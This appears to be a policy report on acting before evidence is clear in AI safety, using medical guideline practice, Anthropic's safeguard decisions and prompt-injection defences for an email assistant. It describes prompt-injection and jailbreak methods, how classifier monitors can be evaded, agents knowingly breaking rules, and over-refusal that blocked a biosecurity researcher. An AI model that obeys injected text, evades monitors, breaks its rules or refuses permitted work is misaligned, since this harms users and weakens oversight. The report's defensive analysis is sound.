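Weak evidence should normally lead to weak advice. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) repeats this rule, with an exception for special circumstances. Andrews and colleagues describe five situations in which strong advice may be justified despite weak evidence, because the panel would have little to regret if the advice proved wrong. The table pairs each situation with an invented decision about the email assistant.

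| Situation | Medical example | Decision about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A measure might help in a life-threatening emergency | Give vitamin K or plasma to a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull | Thieves seem to be stealing customers' files through the assistant: cut off its access to files now |
| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm or cost is well established | Don't scan people from head to toe for cancer, because false alarms lead to anxiety and invasive tests | Don't install a filter that blocks one genuine email in ten if nobody has shown that it stops attacks |
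| Two options seem equally good, and one is clearly less harmful or cheaper | Treat an early stomach lymphoma with antibiotics before trying radiation or surgery | Try a list of approved websites before paying for a second language model to check every link |
| Two options are equally good on strong evidence, and one might be more harmful | In pregnancy, avoid blood-pressure drugs that may harm the baby when others work as well | Two models summarise email equally well, but one seemed easier to fool in a few tests: use the other |
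| The benefit is modest, and there might be a catastrophe | Don't give testosterone to men with prostate cancer | Don't let the assistant make large payments without approval just to save customers a few minutes |

In an emergency, a strong recommendation can rest on indirect evidence. According to MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, the World Health Organization strongly recommended the drug oseltamivir for avian flu using evidence from seasonal flu, because avian flu kills many patients and there was no effective alternative.

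Of the five situations, only the emergency justifies strong advice to adopt something in the hope that it will help. The other four favour the option with less harm, cost or risk of disaster. By this reasoning, an AI company needs less evidence to withhold a risky feature of modest value than to require a costly new safeguard.

In practice, medical panels often give strong advice without such a reason. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, examined American guidelines on heart disease and cancer. They found 354 strong recommendations that rested on low-quality evidence, and only 66 fitted one of the five situations. Of the 354, 302 favoured a treatment. When panels relied on expert consensus, 37% of their recommendations on low-quality evidence were strong without a good reason, compared with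 25% when they used an evidence-based process.

*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, a study of eight other national guidelines, found that most of their strong advice on weak evidence did fit one of the situations, although none of the guidelines explained this. A reader who isn't told the reason for the advice can't judge whether it still applies.

The link check for the email assistant fits none of the five. Its benefit to customers is uncertain, its downside is small but real, and one scam is not a catastrophe. GRADE would therefore support only weak advice, which the company could follow by turning the check on by default and letting customers turn it off. But a guideline panel's advice usually stays in force until the panel next revises it, while the company can set a date for removing its rule. In the worked example, this limited the loss from an unnecessary rule to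 30, compared with 300 for a permanent one. A removal date also leaves the company with little to regret, so it can reasonably make the link check compulsory for six months on evidence that would not justify a permanent rule.

### Allowing use while collecting data

Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, has a policy that resembles such a temporary rule. Since 2005, its "coverage with evidence development" programme has covered some promising treatments only for patients who take part in an approved study. Lin, Tunis and Neumann (2026) explain in *Lessons From TAVR For Medicare's 'Coverage With Evidence Development' Program* that regulators may approve a device while its benefits and risks in everyday use remain uncertain, particularly for older and sicker patients.

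The data have often arrived late or not at all. Medicare had approved 116 studies by July 2023, according to *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* (Janda, Moneer and colleagues, 2025). Only 57 (49%) had reported any results, and 32 (28%) were complete. Some of the others were still recruiting patients, but 14 had ended early and the status of 16 was unknown.

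Decisions came even more slowly. *Coverage With Evidence Development* (Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues, 2022) counted 27 treatments and tests that had come under the policy. Medicare had dropped the study requirement for four, after 4 to 12 years, because it considered the evidence adequate. It had withdrawn national coverage for two others, after 10 and 13 years, and left coverage decisions to regional contractors. The other 21 still had the requirement, although some had joined the programme only recently.

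Four of the 27 had no approved study, so patients could hardly get the treatment. In 2011, for example, Medicare agreed to cover home oxygen for cluster headaches, but only for patients in a study. Nobody set one up, partly because no company expected to make much money from it, and Medicare dropped the policy after ten years. Allowing a practice only on the condition that data is collected can therefore amount to a ban if nobody has a reason to collect the data.

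Where a study does exist, it can be a burden. Hospitals spent more than 12 years sending data on implanted defibrillators to a registry that never became part of their normal work, and they had a strong incentive to stop once Medicare dropped the requirement in 2018. The Alliance for Aging Research, an advocacy group, opposes tying Medicare coverage to study participation and argues in its *Statement on Restrictive Medicare Coverage Policies that Mandate Clinical Study Participation* (2024) that Medicare's new rules would further reduce patients' access to approved treatments.

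Even so, Janda and colleagues found 556 publications from the programme's approved studies, and clinical guidelines had cited about a third of them. The researchers could not tell how much of this work would have happened without the programme. When Medicare updated its decisions, it cited outside studies more often than those it had required, according to *Evaluation of Evidence Informing Medicare’s Coverage With Evidence Development Decision Updates* (2024).

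The US Food and Drug Administration has had similar trouble with accelerated approval, which lets companies sell a drug on early signs of benefit while they run trials to confirm it. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) reports on a study of 46 cancer drugs that received this approval from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit in those trials, but the agency had given 63% regular approval. At least nine drugs must therefore have received regular approval without showing that they helped patients live longer or better. Another 22% had left the market, and 15% were still awaiting a decision after a median of 6.3 years, according to HealthDay's *AACR*.

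Zeitler and colleagues recommend that before Medicare grants coverage, it settle which questions the study must answer, who will pay for it, when Medicare will look at the results and what would count as success. The email company could do the same if it releases the assistant without the link check while it records scams. Its data would be cheaper to collect, because software can record every link. The company would also have to decide in advance what happens if the records are missing or unclear on the review date. Otherwise, the assistant may stay on sale, as some of the cancer drugs did.

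### Where the comparison with AI fails

A medical trial helps later patients because their bodies work in much the same way as those of the people tested. The heart trial's results for 1,455 people could guide the treatment of thousands of others with the same condition. A company that tests one version of a model 1,455 times is in effect examining one patient 1,455 times. It learns a lot about that version but much less about the next one, which may have different training and weaknesses.

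AI models also change much faster than human bodies do. The heart trial followed its patients for ten months on average, and a leading AI model can be out of date in that time. Even Medicare's quickest success took four years, during which an AI company would have replaced its model several times. Findings about how people behave may last longer than findings about a particular model. For example, hospital staff could tick boxes without changing their habits, and an AI company's staff could do the same whichever model they were releasing.

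A drug's side effect usually harms some patients and spares others, but a hidden message that works against one copy of an AI assistant may work against every copy on the same day. Attackers also look for ways around each new safeguard. Some diseases can adapt to treatment, as when bacteria evolve resistance to a drug, but others, such as heart disease, do not.

In some ways AI is easier to study. A tester can send the same message to the same model with and without a safeguard, while a doctor cannot see how a treated patient would have done without the treatment. AI companies can also run large trials quickly. Suppose that scams through the assistant succeed against 2 in every 10,000 customers each month, and that the link check prevents 70% of them. If the company randomly assigned 200,000 consenting customers, half to have the check and half to go without it, it would expect about 6 successful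 scams in the first group and 20 in the second after one month. If the check had no effect, a difference that large would arise in fewer than 1 in 100 such trials. The company could have this answer before it replaced the model, if customers reported their losses. It would need far more customers or more time to study a much rarer harm.

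## How AI companies have acted before the evidence

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used before, although it had not established that the model needed them. The company worried that the model might help people with little training to make a biological weapon. Nine months later, researchers published a randomised controlled trial of how much AI helps novices with the laboratory work involved.

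### Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to add safeguards as its models became more capable. One set, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), became compulsory once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required these safeguards when good evidence was lacking. Anthropic explained that ASL-3 applied if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below the threshold.

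Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need those protections. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. A month earlier, OpenAI had overruled its testers' unease about GPT-4o because its measurements looked good. Anthropic's choice was easier because its test results supported its testers' impressions.

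The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block those that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic also searched conversations for attacks the classifiers had missed, and paid outsiders to find weaknesses. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers.

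Anthropic gave two reasons for acting early that did not depend on Opus 4 being dangerous. It wanted the safeguards ready before a model needed them, and it expected to need practice in running them. It was still evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if they proved unnecessary, but it did not say in the announcement when it would decide.

OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still classed it as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, which triggered stricter safeguards. Two competitors had made the same decision, relying mainly on tests of what their models knew. Only small pilot studies had measured what novices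 could do with that knowledge in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, the participants worked for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They received no teaching beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The available models included Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

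The participants attempted five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The researchers' main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

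| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% (4 of 77) | 7% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Handling small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of AI users and 63% of the others succeeded at growing cells, a significant difference. That comparison is weaker because it leaves out people who dropped out.

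Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. AI users successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

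The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants also made limited use of the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks:

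| Group | Median forecast with AI | Median forecast without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 16% | 8% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists, who know this work best, were the least accurate. Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain this, since virologists get regular feedback on their own experiments but seldom watch untrained people attempt the work without help. However, there were only 17 virologists, so their poor showing could be partly due to chance.

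### What the trial shows about the 2025 decision

The trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 gave novices a large advantage, but it was too small to rule out a worrying one. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without it. Far fewer people succeeded, so they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

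Suppose a company had thought AI was equally likely to make no difference or to double the odds of success. If AI made no difference, a trial like this would find no significant effect about 95% of the time. If AI doubled the odds, the trial would still find no significant effect 64% of the time. The company should therefore lower its estimate of the chance of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. If the alternative to no difference were a tripling, its chance would fall from 50% to 22%. The researchers would have needed at least 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

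The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials or carry out the steps as one continuous project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help or already have some training. The classifiers were off, so the trial did not test whether they would stop anyone.

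Parry and colleagues tried to measure how much the result mattered. Before learning it, 65 forecasters gave a median chance of 0.3% that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Afterwards the median was 0.2%. If the loss were $1 trillion and Anthropic's safeguards prevented 1% of the risk (an invented figure), the safeguards would be worth about $30 million for that year under the first forecast and $20 million under the second. By the threshold formula, the trial was a reason to spend less on safeguards, but it would have reversed the decision only if they cost between those two amounts.

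Anthropic would have gained little by waiting for the trial. Luca Righetti, who helped run it, writes in a post for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. By the time the results came out, the models it had tested were already being replaced.

Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months, to check whether the faster tests that companies use for each release are still reliable. He limits this to releases that a company can partly reverse. A company can add stronger safeguards to a model running on its own computers if a trial shows that they are needed, but not once people have downloaded the weights. He also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because the work takes months and early use reveals mistakes. His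 argument supports Anthropic's wish to practice using safeguards, even if Opus 4 was fairly harmless.

The weakness of Anthropic's approach is that its safeguards could become permanent by default. The company adopted them because it could not rule out a danger, and a trial with 153 participants could not rule it out either. If no affordable study can rule it out, the company's statement that it may remove the safeguards means little.

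### Computer tests and later trials

A second study from February 2026 appears to contradict the first. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

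The study is weaker evidence than the trial. Ten people did six of the eight sets, covering all the written and multiple-choice ones, and alternated between working with and without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Even so, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain an advantage of more than four times.

Both results can be right, because answering a question about laboratory work is different from doing the work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar advantage in written work, where AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to produce a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, although five people in Hong and colleagues'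 trial completed the core tasks without AI. A company that had only the written tests would have greatly overestimated how much AI helped in the laboratory in 2025, much as doctors overestimated heart drugs when they judged them by their effect on heartbeats instead of deaths.

Zhang and colleagues also found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. If people get better at using the models, the advantage in the laboratory could grow even without better models.

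The models have improved too. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where the AI group had failed at assembling DNA. Many of the 56 people whom the original analysis counted as having asked for the right materials had also asked for wrong ones, and then used those. Only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original figure of 12 out of 56 had made it look as though most people lacked the manual skill.

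Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the reason for the low success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, which is a reason to expect newer models to help more, but only a new trial could show how much. Parry and colleagues' forecasters did not expect a dramatic change. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026.

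Researchers have since used the same method to study another danger. In a randomised trial for RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which AISI commissioned, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The study concerns attackers who are less skilled than expert hackers and whose abilities AI might change most.

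### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic had measured the cost of its classifiers before it required them. It published the first figures in February 2025, three months before Opus 4, and figures for a second generation in 2026:

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
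| Result against attacks | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% in 10,000 artificial attacks | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts by testers |

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an even earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical. The table's first-generation figures come from an improved version. That version's rise in refusals could be due to chance, since it amounted to only 19 of the 5,000 conversations Anthropic checked (0.38%).

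The main target was the "universal jailbreak", a way of writing prompts that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on many different questions. In a public test of the first generation, 339 people tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded for five days, but then four people got all eight answers, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

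Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how the company reduced the computing its safeguards needed. Anthropic first replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with one classifier that reads both together. An answer about "food flavourings", for example, looks harmless without the earlier messages that made the phrase a code for dangerous chemicals. This change more than halved successful attacks by human testers but increased computing by 50%. Anthropic then added a first check that needs very little computing because it looks for signs of harmful content in the calculations Claude is already doing. Only conversations it flags go on to the combined classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

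*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, points out a drawback of this design. The strong classifier checks only what the first classifier, which takes less compute to run, has flagged, so it never checks an attack that the first one misses.

Most users will now very rarely have a harmless request refused. In a million harmless requests, the first generation would have refused about 3,800 more than an unguarded model, and the second would refuse about 500 in total. But those 500 are unlikely to be spread evenly across subjects. If they were all questions about advanced biology, and such questions made up 1% of the million requests, then 5% of harmless advanced biology questions would be refused.

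In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Stephen Turner, who works on biosecurity at the University of Virginia, describes asking AI agents to check the facts in a review of the field. Nearly every model he tried eventually refused because of the subject, so he checked the facts by hand. One person's experience does not show how often refusals happen, but it does show that an average over all users can hide serious obstacles for people who work on preventing biological attacks.

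Newer safeguards may also be more expensive than the biology classifiers. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI now monitors its Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour whenever customers have it use tools, and that OpenAI calls the computing cost significant.

In hindsight, these figures strengthen the case for Anthropic's decision. The company accepted a moderate amount of extra computing when the danger was uncertain, and within about a year it had cut that amount by more than 90%. If it had waited for clear evidence, it might have had to introduce the more demanding version in a hurry. But Anthropic could not count on this reduction in May 2025, and other safeguards may not become efficient so quickly.

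### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that had led to its decision about Opus 4. Anthropic (2026) reported that the policy had made the company build stronger safeguards at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. But it also gave three reasons why the policy could not continue unchanged.

The first was what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". The company had expected that a model would clearly pass a threshold, and that this would persuade other companies and governments to act too. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests. Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the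 time such studies ended. Although doubt had been a good enough reason for Anthropic to restrict its own model, it was a weak argument for restricting other companies' models.

Politics was another obstacle, since governments had come to prioritize competitiveness and growth over safety. Finally, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more capable models alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

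The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months, it issues a Risk Report on what its models can do, how they could cause harm and what safeguards are in place. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report.

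Critics saw this as Anthropic dropping its commitments, and the wording gives them a good case. In May 2025 the company described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The roadmap's goals are "nonbinding but publicly-declared". In this report's terms, Anthropic turned some of its binding constraints into advice to itself and to the industry. It did so before reaching the levels where those constraints would have been hardest to keep and most useful to outsiders.

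Anthropic replies that it could have kept the old form by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have been worse. This is a fair point about safeguards that no company can build alone, but it is a less convincing reason to give up a promise to stop, because a company can always decline to train a model, however expensive that would be. The ASL-3 safeguards stayed in place, so the rewrite mostly affected promises about future models.

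The episode also shows that a rule's threshold has to be something people can measure in the time available. "Significantly assist" doesn't specify a number, and the best study anyone had run gave an interval for the effect on novices that ranged from making them less successful to making them more than twice as successful.

### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

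Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much the model helped in practice with finding them. The review therefore gave clearer support for the danger that led to the restriction than for the restriction's intended benefit to defenders.

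The evidence was better than for Opus 4, because a tester who asks a model to break into a program can see whether it succeeds, while nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone make a real weapon. The restriction was also easier to justify because it was temporary and gave defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) announced a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

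A restriction like this can only give the selected organisations time to repair flaws. If the model was seven months ahead of the trend, other developers could be expected to reach the same level by about November 2026, whatever Anthropic did. The restriction's value therefore depends on how many flaws the selected organisations repaired before then.

### The delays of November 2026

Anthropic next applied precautions to its own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The fear is that AI systems will help build better AI systems so quickly that people can't check each one before it shapes the next. Anthropic adopted the wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposed a legal requirement to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before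 a much stronger model helps build its successor.

Two weeks is long enough for automated tests and some red-teaming, but not for a trial like the one in biology, whose laboratory work alone took eight weeks. Almost eight months passed between that trial's first session and the published paper, so even Amodei's 90 days would be too short. The wait therefore helps only with problems that a company can find quickly.

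Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

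The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the essay is a step in the right direction but does not go far enough. The group estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5–7% of the delay's length. One likely reason for the difference is that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued, as did work at other companies.

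The estimate comes from a model of AI progress that nobody can yet check, and it addresses a different question from the one Anthropic set itself. If six weeks of work makes the next model's weights much harder to steal, the delay was worthwhile even if it slowed AI progress by only an afternoon, though Anthropic would have to show what changed in those six weeks. A delay by one company appears to do very little to give society more time to prepare.

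Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also believes companies can develop it safely. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to agree on a slowdown. Nobody can settle the disagreement by measurement, because the time needed depends on how hard it will be to align systems that do not exist yet.

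Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that the pauses earlier that year were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also wanted companies to use the extra time to build serious preventive controls. The 14-day wait is more predictable than the pretraining delay, because it applies to every new frontier model and everyone knows its length in advance. Both are still voluntary, and a company can change its own rules, as Anthropic did when it revised its scaling policy in February.

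## Writing a finding into a binding constraint

A company that decides to act on a finding still has to write a rule that engineers can follow and testers can check. For the hidden-text attack on the email assistant, the rule "be careful with links" would be too vague to bind anyone, and nobody could guarantee compliance with a rule that the assistant must never obey a stranger's text.

### From a report to a class of failure

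Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft's AI red team record the same five things about each finding: the system, the actor, the steps that reproduce the attack, the weakness that makes it possible and the impact. In their email example, the actor is a scammer, the weakness is that the model confuses instructions with data, and the impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware. The actor can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

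To develop a fix, the product teams need to know how to reproduce the failure and which weakness caused it. The red team also uses standard names from public catalogues of attacks and software flaws, such as MITRE ATT&CK and CWE, so engineers can look up unfamiliar problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many findings the product teams fixed, or how quickly.

One of their cases shows why a report should name the weakness as well as the attack. A video service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and an attacker could reach the service's internal systems by uploading a specially made file. The service's engineers fixed this flaw by updating FFmpeg. They also moved FFmpeg to an isolated environment with no network access, so a similar flaw should do less damage in future.

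At the email company, someone other than the original tester should repeat the attack and count the results. Suppose 62 of 400 attempts succeed. The testers then change one thing at a time, such as where the text is hidden, what it asks for or which version of the model reads it. Suppose the attack works from the body of a message, an attachment or a calendar invitation, and can also make the assistant show a false phone number. If it had worked only from attachments, the fault might have been in the software that opens them, and a rule about links would not have fixed it.

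These variations help the company decide how broadly to define the failure. "Hidden text produces a link" is too narrow because visible text might do the same, while "The assistant makes mistakes with email" is too broad for an engineer to know what to change. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model that reads untrusted text can produce any output, including any private information in what it reads. The company could therefore define the failure as a stranger's text controlling what the assistant shows the customer. That definition is too narrow if the next successful attack falls outside it.

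### Three published rules for agents

Others have already written rules for this weakness. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against giving an agent all three of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could control, and a way to send information out. He counts loading an image or showing a link for the user to click as ways to send information out, because the web address can contain private data. He doesn't accept filters as a substitute for the rule, since one that catches 95% of attacks would still fail by the standards of web security.

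Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this warning into a design rule four months later. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta illustrates the rule with an email bot, which could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders or by working without private data. The bot could also read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

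Both rules exclude an assistant that reads all of a user's mail and answers strangers while the user is asleep. Meta admits that some highly sought-after products will not fit, such as background agents, where asking for approval would be disruptive.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to build such an agent, each of which leaves an attacker something:

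| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing through the data, because the model never reads it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get that one document misclassified |
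| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Tamper with text that the second model writes, such as a draft reply |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, and the program then handles the untrusted text | Change the content of an action, as with a fixed plan |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps that come before the deletion |

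These patterns limit the tasks an agent can do, by design. For example, an agent that analyses a database without reading the results cannot judge whether they answer the user's question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little capability, because it seldom needs to choose its actions based on what a stranger has written.

The company's assistant could comply with much of this and still show the scammer's link. It reads strangers' messages and private mail but cannot send anything, so it passes Meta's rule unless the company counts a link as communication with the outside world, as Willison would. Meta also notes that its rule does not cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. Under the dual-model pattern, the model without tools would still write the summary and could include the link. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues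 warn about links in an agent's output, but the company has to work out how to control them itself.

### Evidence since 2025

Researchers keep demonstrating attacks on products that combine Willison's three properties. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes cases involving Salesforce, Notion, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft between September 2025 and July 2026. These cases are strong evidence that the combination is dangerous, but they don't show how often criminals exploit it. Willison told The Economist in September 2025 that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way. No study seems to have compared losses from products that follow these rules with losses from products that don't.

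Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best evidence that the rules may become unnecessary. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. In auto mode, a classifier checks its actions and blocks risky ones, so the user doesn't have to approve each action. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. An Anthropic employee wrote that the company should have called the article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Meta intended its rule to last only until developers could reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, so a good enough result would be a reason to drop the rule.

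This result is not yet good enough. If the ten attempts at a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, each model faced only about 72 independent tests, and by the rule of three its true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model. Even with auto mode off and no other safeguards, they succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test could show very little of the classifier's effect. Separately, Apollo Research, a safety company, designed attacks to get past the classifier, which missed 7% of them even after Anthropic strengthened it. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any such classifier would stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of its task.

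### Choosing the rule's strength

An instruction to the model is the easiest rule to write, but it isn't binding, because the model may ignore it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) placed rules in the documents that agents used for realistic work and examined 1,016 cases in which an agent carried on with the task and broke a rule. In 99.1% of them, the agent had already opened the text containing the rule. In 87 of 98 cases examined more closely, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it, and the usual justification was the user's goal. Making the rules easier to find would therefore have prevented few of these violations. The figures don't show how often agents obey rules, because they cover only violations.

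Agents seem especially bad at following rules that tell them to stop. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects that restrict contributions from AI. Without a reminder, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, and none obeyed a rule to refuse the work or hand it to a person. When the researchers quoted the ban on AI work to the agents, one agent refused 10% of the time and the other three still never did. The agents were better at following rules that only added a step. Two of them disclosed their use of AI in more than three-quarters of runs when the researchers quoted the disclosure rule. Each result rests on only 25 to 30 runs, and newer models may do better.

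A company therefore needs a rule that binds its own staff or software. It has at least five options, from weakest to strongest:

| Strength | For the email assistant | When it fits | Sign that it was the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test item | Testers try the attack on every new version and report the result | The failure does little harm, or nobody knows yet how much | Version after version goes out with the same failure |
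| Monitoring | Software records every link and alerts staff to suspicious ones | Staff can step in before much harm is done | Staff learn about scams from the victims |
| Default setting | The link check is on, but customers can turn it off | Customers differ in how much risk they accept | Most customers turn it off, or most victims had done so |
| Launch block | No version goes to customers without the link check | The harm is hard to undo, and staff can verify the safeguard before launch | Teams call their launches "trials" to avoid the rule |
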